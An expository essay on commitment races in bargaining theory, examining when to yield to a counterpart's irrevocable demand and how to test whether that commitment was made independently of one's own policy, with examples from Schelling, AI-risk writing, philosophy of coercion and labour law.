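# Verifying whether a counterpart's commitment was made independently of one's own policy

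## Commitment races and the rule of ignoring commitments aimed at you

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a binding restriction that a party places on its own future action, which others can learn of and the party cannot easily undo. Union negotiators make one when they stir up their members so much that they would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2 an hour. A government makes one when it negotiates under a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. Giving up options in this way often gets a party a better deal, because the other side must then choose between the terms on offer and no deal.

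If you are known for giving way to commitments, everyone who deals with you has a reason to make them. If you never give way, you will sometimes wreck a deal with someone who committed for unrelated reasons and could not have been deterred. One proposed defence is to give way unless the counterpart committed because of how it expected you to respond. Applying this defence requires finding out when and why the counterpart committed, and it may have good reason to mislead you about both.

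### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic statement in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a buyer who wants to persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The claim is false and so hard to prove, but the buyer can make it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet, and who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, accepts $16,000.

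The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and the bet is hard to undo. A buyer who binds himself in secret merely loses flexibility. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The harder it is to reach the third party and strike such a bargain, the stronger the buyer's commitment. Both conditions are part of the definition above, and they matter later because a commitment that its maker can quietly reverse gives you no reason to yield to it.

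Game theorists usually illustrate the point with Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a road wide enough for one, and each can swerve or go straight. The table lists your payoff first, then the other driver's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **You go straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

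If the other driver is going to swerve, you do best by going straight (+1 against 0). If the other driver is going straight, you do best by swerving (−1 against −1000). So the game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. Suppose the other driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where you can see it. This removes the left-hand column, leaving you to choose between −1 and −1000, so you swerve. Schelling, using a phrase from accident law, says the committed driver leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

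The same structure appears when you and a counterpart have 10 units to divide. An even split would give each of you 5. Before you talk, the counterpart irreversibly commits to demanding 8, and you can confirm that it has done so. If you give way, you get 2 and the counterpart gets 8. If you refuse, you both get 0. Taken on its own, the choice is easy, since giving way leaves you better off. The size of the demand hardly matters, because even a demand for 9 would leave you 1.

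### The race to commit first

If a committed party has the advantage over an uncommitted one, each party wants to be the one that commits. Schelling illustrated this with an imagined culture in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there reduces to making the first firm offer, because the other side can only take it or leave it, and takes it. He then supposed that the parties bargain by post, where an offer binds its sender once signed but is unknown to the other side until it arrives. Their letters can cross, leaving each party bound to terms the other has already ruled out, and no sale takes place even though both wanted one.

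In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, turned this into a general worry about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and so attach no weight to how their present options came about. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who they think might capitulate without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives they find, including incentives that somebody else set up to exploit them. The counterpart's demand for 8 may be outrageous, but a consequentialist in this sense ignores how the demand arose and compares only the 2 it gets by accepting with the 0 it gets by refusing.

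When two of these agents meet, each can see that the other will submit to any commitment it learns about in time. Each therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, which creates a commitment race. In ordinary life, reputation slows the race. Even a consequentialist will not hand over his lunch money if doing so brings more bullies next week. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this to stop the race.

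Racing also leads to bad commitments. An agent that waited would know more about the world and the other party and would commit more sensibly, but while it waits it may learn of a commitment that it then feels compelled to obey. Everyone would be better off if everyone thought for longer, yet each agent gains by thinking for less time than the others. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a resulting disaster in which two AI systems each rewrite themselves early on to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard mathematical accounts of a fair split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the parties gains in proportion to the most that each could have hoped for.

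Two such reasonable principles can conflict. Suppose again that there are 10 units to divide, but party B has no use for more than 5 of them, while party A can use all 10. The product of the gains is largest at 5 each, so that is Nash's solution. A could get at most 10 and B at most 5, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A twice as much as B, or about 6.7 and 3.3. If B has committed to Nash's solution and A to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their demands add up to about 11.7 units, more than the 10 available. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but each sees the other's demand as bullying, which it has already committed to punish.

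These claims are open to dispute. Kokotajlo called his own claims vague and weakly held, though an edit of September 2020 calls the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. To the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replied that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and that reputation might restrain it less. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is little time pressure. A party can deliberate for as long as it likes, provided that it finishes before it looks at the other side's commitment and before its deliberation grows too elaborate for anyone else to reproduce and read off the result. The post's author soon had doubts about whether a party can think hard about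 its position without also picturing the other side accurately enough for that side's threats to affect it.

### What "first" means

The crossing letters show that the dates of commitments don't reliably show who won a race. A commitment signed on Monday has no influence on a party that binds itself on Tuesday without having heard of it. Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline, and what matters is which commitments it had learned about when it chose.

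One party can also learn another's policy, meaning its full rule for responding to whatever the other side does, by predicting it before the other acts. Suppose the counterpart signs its demand for 8 in January, after working out from your past dealings with others that you always give way, and you don't hear of the counterpart until March. It moved first by the calendar, but you came first in the order that matters, because its decision took your policy into account and not the reverse. A reputation for refusing would have removed its reason to sign, even though you had never heard of it.

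Writers on decision theory call this ordering logical time, a notion that abramdemski (2018) set out in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. One decision comes before another in logical time if whoever made the later one took the earlier one into account, by observation or by prediction. When the letters cross and neither writer gave any thought to the other, neither decision came first. A trustworthy date on a contract can therefore rule out that the counterpart had watched you act, but it cannot by itself rule out that they had predicted you.

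### The conditional rule

The rule first came up as a problem with the argument in the April 2025 post, which held that races resolve peacefully if each side commits to a fair demand before looking at the other's. A few days later, the post's author noticed that either side could add an exception for "a rock with an ultimatum", meaning an agent that has irrevocably bound itself. The exception is to yield to such a rock if it became one before it realised that you would make this exception. Adding the exception seems to have no downside. You get something from rocks that you would otherwise have fought, and you create no new rocks, because the exception excludes every agent whose decision depended on it. The author thought this might be a fatal flaw, because it seemed to let rocks win again as long as they did not know that they would.

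The general conditional rule is to give way to a commitment only if the counterpart made it independently of your own policy. A commitment is independent, roughly, if its maker would have made it whatever your policy was, and responsive if its maker made it because of what it knew or expected about your policy. For example, if a counterpart's founders wrote into an unalterable charter, long before they could have known of you, that it must take 8 units out of every 10, its commitment is independent. If a counterpart studied you last week and then adopted the same charter, word for word, its commitment is responsive.

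The rule falls between two simpler policies, always giving way and never giving way. If you always give way, a counterpart that can anticipate this gets 5 units by splitting evenly and 8 by committing, so it commits. If you never give way and the counterpart expects you to hold firm, it gets 5 by splitting and 0 by committing, so it splits. Refusal therefore works by changing what the counterpart does beforehand. Schelling makes the same point about threats. He says the time to show obstinacy is before the other party commits itself, and that it does no good to disbelieve the threat or be out of town when the messenger arrives. Your policy could not have changed what the counterpart with the old charter did, so refusing loses your 2 units and its 8 without preventing anything.

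| Your policy | Your units against a counterpart that responds to your policy | Your units against a counterpart bound to 8 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 2 | 2 |
| Never give way | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional rule, with perfect knowledge | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row takes the better figure from each column. It assumes that responsive counterparts know your policy and settle for an even split once commitment no longer benefits them, and that you never mistake one sort of counterpart for the other. If you can mistake them, two errors become possible.

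One error is to give in to a disguised commitment, which is a responsive commitment that the counterpart presents as independent. This error is easy to overlook because giving in gets you 2 units, while refusing would get you 0. But if the counterpart had expected the disguise to fail, it would have split evenly and you would have received 5, so you lose 3 units each time a disguise fools you. Giving in also teaches other counterparts that disguise is profitable. The opposite error is to refuse an independent commitment, in which case you immediately lose 2 units, the counterpart loses 8, and nobody is deterred.

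The balance between the two depends on how common each sort of counterpart is. Suppose that in a hundred encounters, ten counterparts are bound to 8 regardless. Always giving way earns 200 units in total, never giving way earns 450, and the conditional rule with perfect knowledge earns 470. The rule's advantage over never giving way is only 20 units, so seven successful disguises, which lose 3 units each, more than erase it. A careless verifier therefore does worse than someone who always refuses when independent commitments are rare, but always refusing does worse when they are common.

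The rule is also hard to follow through on. Once someone has made a demand they cannot withdraw, giving way is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0, however the demand came about. A party that follows the rule has to turn down 2 units when it concludes that the commitment was responsive, and counterparts have to believe beforehand that it will. The conditional rule is therefore itself a policy that you must be able to bind yourself to, and that others may try to anticipate.

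Applying the rule takes several steps, and their order matters. First, independence needs a definition exact enough to test, since "whatever your policy was" leaves a good deal unspecified. Second, the rule must not give counterparts a new reason to race. Third, one has to know how a counterpart can disguise a responsive commitment as an independent one, and either establish when it actually committed or arrange that neither side can see the other before both have committed. Because even an early commitment can be based on a prediction of one's policy, one also has to ask why the counterpart committed, using the reasons it gives, records of its reasoning and, if it is a program, its code. Finally, one has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, including whether to refuse only some of the time.

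## Deciding what "independent of my policy" means

A counterpart whose founders wrote its charter long before they could have heard of you is an easy case, but most cases are harder. One counterpart might have bound itself last week, well after you settled your policy, without knowing that you exist. Another might have read a lot about you and ignored it. A third might know nothing about you but have noticed that people usually give way. People can reasonably disagree about which of these commitments are independent, because "its maker would have done the same whatever your policy was" has at least four readings.

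### Four tests

Under the simplest definition, a commitment is independent if the counterpart made it before you settled your policy. Checking this takes only a date, but dates mislead here for the same reasons as in a commitment race. A counterpart that committed after you settled your policy, without having heard of you, would wrongly fail the test, and one that predicted your policy and committed before you settled it would pass.

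An information test uses contact instead of dates. A commitment is independent if no information passed from you to its maker before the maker bound itself, whether by observation, by report or through past dealings. This test correctly counts a commitment as independent when it comes from a latecomer that has never heard of you, but it is too strict when the maker knows about you and the knowledge makes no difference. A shopkeeper with fixed prices may know how badly you want a coat and still charge you the same as everyone else, yet the test would wrongly deny that the price is independent.

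Under the counterfactual test, a commitment is independent if its maker would have made the same one had your policy been different. The shop passes because it would have charged a harder bargainer the same price. A counterpart fails if it studied you and would have asked for less had it found you firmer.

The logical test is stricter still. A commitment passes only if its maker's reasoning did not depend on any prediction of reasoning like yours. Suppose a counterpart that has never heard of you commits to demanding 8 units out of 10 because it expects most people to give way. It would have made the same commitment if you alone had been firmer, so the commitment passes the counterfactual test. But it fails the logical test, because the counterpart relied on a prediction about people who reason much as you do.

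### The counterfactual test as a formula

Symbols make the last two tests easier to compare. Treat the maker's decision as a procedure F with two inputs. One input, x, is how the maker expects you to respond to a demand. The other, s, is everything else that bears on its decision, such as its needs, its costs and its legal duties. The output is the demand to which it binds itself, so for the counterpart that takes 8 of the 10 units, F(x, s) = 8. Now let e(p) stand for what the maker would have expected of you if your policy had been p. A commitment passes the counterfactual test if

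F(e(p), s) = 8 for every policy p that you might have had,

and it passes the logical test if

F(x, s) = 8 for every expectation x that the maker might have had.

Any commitment that passes the logical test also passes the counterfactual one, because each e(p) is one of the possible expectations. The converse is false. Suppose a maker demands 8 from people it expects to give way and 5 from people it expects to refuse. If it has watched you, a firmer policy would have changed its expectation and lowered its demand to 5, so the commitment fails both tests. If it has never seen you and assumes that everyone gives way, e(p) is the same for every p. It would have demanded 8 whatever your policy was, so the commitment passes the counterfactual test. The commitment still fails the logical test, because the maker would have demanded 5 if it had expected you to refuse.

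Applying these formulas involves choices that the everyday wording hides, including which policies p can range over. If p could be "pay 20 units to anyone who stays uncommitted", hardly any commitment would be independent, since almost every maker would take the 20 units. The policies should therefore differ only in how you answer demands, and comparing "always give way" with "never give way" is usually enough. This comparison also avoids circularity, because the conditional rule already contains the word "independently", so you can't test a commitment's independence by asking how its maker would have responded to that rule.

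A second choice concerns s. A maker's appetite for large shares seems to belong there, as a plain fact about the maker. But suppose it acquired the appetite on purpose, because an immovable party gets more out of people like you. Its present procedure gives 8 whatever it expects, while the decision that gave it this procedure depended entirely on what it expected. One has to test that earlier decision too. (Making oneself immovable on purpose is also one of the main ways to disguise a responsive commitment.)

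The phrase "had your policy been different" is the hardest part to interpret. If your policy follows from the way you reason, then supposing that the same reasoning had led to a different policy is like supposing that a sum had a different answer. In everyday life, people manage well enough by imagining the smallest change that would have made you refuse and keeping the rest of the world the same. That works when the maker of the commitment was watching you in particular. When the maker was predicting what people who reason as you do would choose, it is unclear whether those other people should stay the same too. There is no agreed theory of this, and one of the hard cases below depends on the answer.

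### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing disastrous conflicts between powerful AI systems, distinguished two notions that closely match the two formulas. It was studying a different problem, "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they began with. For example, two parties might agree that if talks break down, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Such an agreement makes failure less harmful, so a party may demand more. Its counterpart will therefore join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands.

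The agenda gives two candidate definitions of that condition. A party satisfies participation independence if its demands are the same as they would have been had its counterpart stayed out of the agreement. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if its demands are the same as they would have been had it known, before setting them, that the counterpart would stay out. Suppose a party demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would stay out. Participation independence holds because the demand doesn't depend on whether the counterpart actually takes part. Foreknowledge independence fails because the party's expectations about the counterpart affected the demand when the party set it.

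The argument for requiring participation independence is that a counterpart that joins is in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that the argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers think it important. One attraction is that a party that satisfies it makes the same demands it would have made if it had no agreement to rely on, so if others decline to join, attempting the agreement has not made conflict with them more likely. The Center calls its definitions working versions and isn't confident that it will keep them.

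The difference between changing a fact and changing somebody's belief about it carries over. Participation independence varies what the counterpart does, as the counterfactual formula varies your policy. Foreknowledge independence varies what the party believed beforehand, as the logical formula varies x. In one of the agenda's worked examples, the parties choose their strategies without seeing each other, so neither's choice would have changed if the other had chosen differently. Likewise, a commitment maker that cannot see you passes the counterfactual test automatically, however much its forecasts of you shaped its demand.

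The agenda also separates when a party chooses its strategy from when that strategy produces a demand. The same distinction applies to commitments. A charter might bind its owner to demand 8 from anyone with a record of giving way and 5 from everyone else. Even if the founders wrote it a century ago without knowing anything about you, the demand you receive would still depend on your policy. One therefore has to test whether both the charter's adoption and its demand in your case are independent of your policy.

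Other parts of the agenda don't carry over. The alternative it considers is a single act, staying out of an agreement, whereas the conditional rule covers your whole way of answering demands. A party that doubts its counterpart's independence can decline the agreement and bargain as it would have anyway, while a party with the same doubt that follows the conditional rule ends up with nothing. The rule does appear in the agenda in a general form, as a speculative possibility for further study: advanced AI systems might make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory that produced each other's commitments. According to the agenda, the 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that it builds on requires parties to verify exactly how each other's commitments would have responded to different ones. The agenda leaves open whether some schemes could do without this verification,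 which parties can attempt most directly by reading each other's code.

### Six hard cases

In the table, you settled your policy ten years ago, the landlord checked your references before renting to you last year, and somebody who had studied you sent the delegate out this morning. "Yes" means the case counts as independent.

| Case | Timing | Information | Counterfactual | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
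| A boulder rolling at you | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A charging animal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord who evicts for non-payment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that bound itself long ago because "agents in general" give way | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stubborn temperament produced by evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A delegate with no authority to bargain, on its own | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
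| The same delegate, judged by its sender | No | No | No | No |

The timing column is close to useless, because it has "no" for the boulder and "yes" for the agent that was counting on people to give way.

You should obviously swerve for the boulder, and it would be odd to call that a concession. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that almost all theorists assume only a person or a group can coerce, and circumstances cannot. The counterfactual test gives the same result without requiring a decision about what counts as a person, which is useful when you face a company or a piece of software. If somebody pushed the boulder to make you swerve, the commitment to examine is that person's.

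The charging animal fails the information test only because it has seen where you are standing, which gives it no information about how you respond to charges. The test would work better if it covered only information about your policy. An animal that breaks off its charge when its target stands firm does respond to your policy, but that means it wasn't committed to charging.

The landlord does take expectations into account. He expects most tenants to pay rather than move out, and he draws your attention to the eviction clause so that you will pay. But he would still evict you if he expected you never to pay, because a flat with a non-paying tenant earns him nothing and the next tenant will pay rent. His commitment passes the logical test as long as "depend" means that a different forecast would have changed the result. If using any forecast counted as dependence, no business would pass.

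The landlord's case also suggests a quick check of whether the party making a commitment gains by carrying it out. The landlord does. The counterpart that demands 8 gets nothing if you refuse, so it must have had some other reason to bind itself, and your expected response is an obvious candidate. If the landlord couldn't find a new tenant and evicted at a loss to keep his remaining tenants paying, his commitment would rest on a forecast of how tenants in general respond to evictions.

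That brings in the agent that bound itself because agents in general give way. Suppose it gets 5 from an even split, 8 when the other side gives way to its commitment, and 0 when the other side refuses. Committing is better than splitting evenly if more than 62.5% of the people it meets give way (5 divided by 8). It correctly believes that 90% do, so it expects an average of 7.2 and commits. Your refusal alone could not have changed that. But suppose you belong to a large group whose members respond alike because they reason alike, and this group makes up 40% of the people it meets. If the whole group refused, only 50% would give way, and the agent would expect 4 from committing, so it would split evenly instead. If the group made up only 10%, then 80% would still give way, and the agent would expect 6.4 and commit anyway.

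The strict logical test is therefore too strict, because an agent that would have made the same commitment even if everyone who reasons like you refused has not responded to reasoning like yours in any way that refusal could change. When the group is large enough, though, the commitment is worth making because the group's members are willing to give way. Each member is right that they would lose 2 units by refusing and change nothing, but when they all act on that, the agent's forecast that they will give way comes true. Decision theorists disagree about whether your choice should take account of others whose reasoning will lead them to the same choice. If it should, the best definition for the conditional rule is that a commitment is independent if its maker would have made the same one had it expected you, and everyone who reasons as you do, to refuse. If it should not, the plain counterfactual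 test is right, and people who follow the conditional rule will sometimes give way to commitments that exist only because people follow it.

A person with an inborn stubborn streak may hold out for 8 without any forecast at all. The streak itself has a history, however. Walking away from deals is costly when the other side stands firm, so the trait presumably spread because rivals often backed down. Evolution makes no predictions, but it did respond to how creatures like us behave. I would not count

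 that against the stubborn person, because the selection happened among ancestors, and nothing that you or your contemporaries decide can reach back to it. Things change if the selection is still going on. A firm that promotes negotiators who hold out and dismisses the rest will soon have a stubborn staff, and its owners can see how people like you respond to them. The commitment to examine is then the firm's.

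Delegates work the same way. A clerk who has no power to authorise refunds will refuse you exactly as he refuses everyone, and examined alone he passes every test except timing. But whether the commitment is independent depends on why his employer withheld the power, which you can't learn by examining the clerk. If the employer did it because customers give up when nobody they deal with can make an exception, the commitment is responsive. If the employer did it to stop clerks from giving refunds to their friends, the commitment is independent, however much the employer knows about you.

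### When only the size of the demand depended on you

The formulas classify a commitment as either independent or not, but some commitments are partly independent. Suppose a counterpart's statutes require it to take at least 6 units out of 10, and it committed to taking 8 after learning that you give way. Facing a firmer party, it would have committed to 6. The commitment to 8 fails the counterfactual test, but treating this counterpart like one that would otherwise have split evenly ignores the 6 units it would have demanded anyway.

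One possible measure is the fraction of the demand above an even split that depended on you. Here the counterpart demands 3 units more than an even split, and 2 of those 3 depended on you, so the commitment is two-thirds responsive. The fraction is 0 for the counterpart with the old charter and 1 for one that would have settled for 5. The measure still depends on the choice of test, because the agenda's party that demands 60% scores 0 if the test varies only whether its counterpart takes part and 1 if the test varies what the party knew beforehand.

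The fraction also shows how much you lose by giving in. Accepting the demand for 8 leaves you 2 units, whereas a reputation for firmness would have got you 4. You therefore lose 2 units, compared with the 3 you would lose if the commitment were fully responsive to your policy. The natural extension of the conditional rule is to accept any demand up to the amount the counterpart would have demanded anyway and to refuse anything higher. You have to adopt this rule before the counterpart commits, because once it has bound itself to 8 you can no longer accept 6. You also need to know what it would have demanded, which is harder to establish than whether you influenced it at all. For instance, a landlord may be ready to evict whatever your policy is, but charge extra rent because he knows you can't easily move.

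### Threats, offers and the baseline

Philosophers have long worked on a related question, how a threat differs from an offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the modern debate began with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick held, roughly, that one person coerces another out of an action by credibly announcing a consequence that makes the action less attractive, so that the other refrains partly to avoid it. But ordinary offers have the same form. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if you pay has also attached an unwelcome consequence to not paying. Nozick therefore compared the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Turning down a threat would leave you worse off than the baseline, while turning down an offer would not.

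"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, but then an electricity company seems to coerce customers when it cuts them off for not paying, since they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer relied on what the recipient is entitled to. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is unstable. For example, a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet he has only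 made a poorer offer.

Compared with no deal, the demand for 8 units offers you 2 units. Compared with an even split, it threatens to take away 5 if you refuse. Neither comparison shows why the counterpart bound itself, because a baseline measures what happens to you, while independence depends on what the counterpart would have done if your policy had been different. The slave owner's beatings are independent of the slave's policy, since he beat the slave before he wanted anything in return, but his proposal to stop is still coercive. A blackmailer who threatens to report your crimes, on the other hand, is threatening something he is entitled to do. Kiener describes how some theorists cover such cases by adding a condition that a proposal is illegitimate if it ties a legitimate act to an improper demand. The counterfactual test covers the blackmailer without that condition if he would not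 have threatened somebody he expected to refuse.

Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings is more closely related. A second handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), illustrates it with an employer who announces that he will close his plant if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if he would rather stay open, or doesn't care either way, and commits to closing in order to deter the vote. It is a warning if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to inform the workers. The disputed case is the employer who would rather close but announces it in order to influence the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, as with a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher hopes to change the student's behaviour, but she isn't failing him in order to change it.

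The disputed case is easy under the conditional rule. The employer would close no matter what he expected the workers to do, so his commitment to closing is independent of their policy, and only his decision to mention it responded to them. Workers who vote against the union to keep their jobs are responding to a fact they could not have changed by being known to be stubborn.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew this line for real employers in NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co., also in 1969. It held that an employer may predict the effects of a union if he bases the prediction on objective fact and describes probable consequences "beyond his control", or if he reports a "management decision already arrived at" to close the plant. Otherwise he is threatening retaliation. One employer, the Sinclair Company, had told its workers that a "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike and that the plant would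 probably shut. Sinclair lost, partly because the union had not yet made any demands and partly because the company admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

The part about consequences beyond the employer's control comes close to the counterfactual test. The part about a decision already arrived at, taken alone, is a timing test, and it has that test's weakness. An employer who decides in January to close if the workers unionise, purely to deter them, has also already arrived at his decision when he announces it in June. Employers would have a reason to make such decisions early if doing so earned them the benefit of the doubt.

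## What the conditional rule does to a counterpart's incentives

Better checking would stop employers from deciding early to earn the benefit of the doubt, because a court that could see their reasons would not care about the date. But a rule for judging commitments can change which commitments people make even without deception. To isolate that effect, suppose you can always tell whether a commitment is independent, meaning that its maker would have made it even if they had expected you, and everyone who reasons as you do, to refuse. Would the conditional rule then be a good one to follow?

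### The argument for yielding to rocks

The case in the April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* for yielding to some "rocks" (parties that have irrevocably bound themselves) comes down to four premises:

1. Some counterparts have already bound themselves to demand 8 and would have done so whatever your policy was.
2. When you meet one of them, you get 2 units by giving way and 0 by refusing.
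3. Your readiness to give way to them creates no more of them, because it doesn't extend to anyone whose decision it affected.
4. You should adopt a policy that gains you something in some encounters and costs you nothing in the others.

The second premise is arithmetic, but the first is a matter of fact, and the post gives a reason to think that such counterparts are rarer than the thought experiments suggest. Stories about commitment races often feature an agent so simple that you only have to think about it to see that negotiation is hopeless. In real life, according to the post, an agent like that is either as stupid as a rock, and so has no power, or was created by more intelligent beings, in which case you are dealing with those beings. The argument still holds if you meet only one such counterpart in your life, because yielding to it gets you 2 units.

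The argument depends mostly on the third premise. That premise is true by definition for any single encounter, but it leaves out the possibility that the number of rocks grows without anyone deciding to become one.

Suppose that parties meet at random and that a fraction r of them come into the world already bound to 8. The rest follow the conditional rule and split evenly with each other. Two rocks that meet get nothing. On average, then,

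a rock gets 8(1 − r), and

a rule-follower gets 5(1 − r) + 2r = 5 − 3r.

If one party in ten is a rock, rocks average 7.2 units and rule-followers 4.7. If parties that do well last longer or leave more successors, rocks will spread until the two averages are equal, when six parties in ten are rocks (r = 0.6). Everybody then averages 3.2 units, compared with 5 without rocks. If the others always refused, rocks would average 0 and die out.

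Every rock in this story would pass an accurate test of independence, because it was born that way and never considered anybody's policy. There is also no owner whose decision you could examine instead, as there was with the firm that promotes stubborn negotiators. So the third premise can hold for each rock and still fail for the population. This matters a great deal where bargainers multiply by winning, but little where independent commitments come from charters that people wrote for local reasons and that nobody inherits.

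### A reward for not knowing

The post's author had a different doubt, that rocks might win again as long as they didn't know they would. Suppose a counterpart has no particular need for 8 and could as easily ask for 5. It might commit to 8 on a whim, before it has heard of you or thought about how people respond. Or it might learn your policy first and then do whatever is best for it. The table shows how many units the counterpart gets in each case.

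| Your policy | Counterpart commits to 8 on a whim | Counterpart learns your policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 8 | 8 |
| Never give way | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional rule | 8 | 5 |

Learning about you makes the counterpart worse off only under the conditional rule. Knowing your policy lowers its payoff by 3 units, because any commitment it then makes to get you to yield counts as responsive. Against someone who never yields, the same knowledge raises its payoff by 5 units. The conditional rule therefore gives others a reason to wish they had committed before learning about you, and that wish drives a commitment race.

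A party might deliberately avoid learning your policy to collect the reward. It would reason that some of the people it will meet follow the conditional rule, and that with them it would get 5 if it looked at their policies before committing and 8 if it committed without looking. This reasoning is a forecast of how people like you respond, so the commitment is responsive even though the party learned nothing about you in particular. The plain counterfactual test checks only whether your own policy made a difference, so the commitment would pass and you would be rewarding people for not looking. That is a reason to prefer the definition that covers everyone who reasons as you do, and it is separate from the dispute in decision theory that the definition depends on.

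Under that definition, if checking is perfect, parties can receive the reward only by accident. They can't race to commit early for a reward they don't know about, so the doubt is less serious than it first looks. The doubt returns when checking is imperfect, because a party that really does need 8 will then want to commit before it hears of you, to make its good faith easier to prove.

A commenter on the post argued that the exception covers very little, because refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, even if what remains can no longer make decisions. On this view, you are negotiating with whoever chose to become a rock. The post's author had assumed that one party can influence another in this way only if the other deliberately simulates it in enough detail to predict its choice, so a simple mind that cannot simulate you cannot be responding to you. The author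 came to doubt this assumption because a complicated mind may reach its decisions through simpler patterns of reasoning, some of which a simpler mind can imagine and be influenced by.

That seems right for ordinary bullies. A schoolboy who demands lunch money has no model of how his victim deliberates, but he has noticed that children hand it over. A party counts as ignorant, and so gets the 8 units, only if it committed itself without relying on the expectation that anyone would back down, and few bargainers meet that condition.

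### When both sides follow the rule

Perfect knowledge of the facts isn't always enough to apply the rule. Suppose you and a counterpart each committed to demand 8, for your own reasons and without having heard of each other. Each commitment includes the same exception, that its maker will give way if the other's commitment was independent of the maker's policy. When you meet, each of you has to work out whether the exception applies.

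You might judge independence only by why the counterpart adopted its commitment. If it had never heard of you and had its own reasons, you count its commitment as independent and give way. The counterpart reasons the same way and gives way to you. Each of you takes 2 units, and 6 go unclaimed. This is strange but not disastrous, because neither commitment is still in force and you can negotiate over the 6.

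You could instead test whether the demand the counterpart is making today is independent of your policy. The counterpart would insist on 8 against somebody who always gives way and drop the demand against somebody who had committed to 8 regardless, so its demand depends on your policy. Yours depends on its policy in the same way. Each of you finds the other responsive and refuses, and you both get 0. Requiring both the policy's adoption and the present demand to be independent works well against a charter that singles out soft bargainers, but here it leads to the worst outcome for two parties that never meant to exploit anyone.

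Asking who decided first in logical time doesn't help either. If you settled your position and the counterpart then adjusted to you, your commitment is independent and the counterpart gives way, so you get 8 and it gets 2. If it settled first, it gets 8 and you get 2. Both accounts are consistent, each party prefers a different one, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. This is the game of Chicken again, except that each party tries to commit by arguing that it decided first in logical time instead of by throwing out the steering wheel. Checking also creates dependence where there was none, because a party that inspects the other's policy before acting makes its own conduct depend on what it finds. Two programs that each ran the other to see what it would do would never finish.

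One way out is to judge each commitment without its exception. Each side then has a plain commitment to 8, made in ignorance of the other's policy, which is independent. Both parties then give way and bargain over what is left. A counterpart that committed to 8 because it knew about your exception would still fail the test, since it would not have made even the plain commitment if it had expected you to refuse.

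Another approach is to prevent the circle from forming. *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for dissolving some commitment races, gives each commitment a "freeze time", when it becomes final. A commitment can depend on another's final decision only if it freezes later, so no two commitments can depend on each other's. The protocol also forbids users to reveal a final decision before its freeze time, and enforces this by letting anyone who learns the decision early cancel it. If a party showed you its demand for 8 early, you could cancel that demand.

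The proposal is meant to limit racing to a single race at the very beginning, after which the parties' speed makes no difference. That race might remain because a party whose commitment freezes first can't adapt to anybody. If it has demanded 8, a party that freezes later has to choose between 2 and 0. A party that expected to do well in an ordinary race would also have little reason to sign up, since it would be exchanging a commitment that nobody can cancel for one that others sometimes can.

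### Withdrawing any demand that clashes

A simpler exception would not depend on why the counterpart made its commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. Because verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Each could instead commit to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it withdraws. If both do this, their incompatible commitments do no harm.

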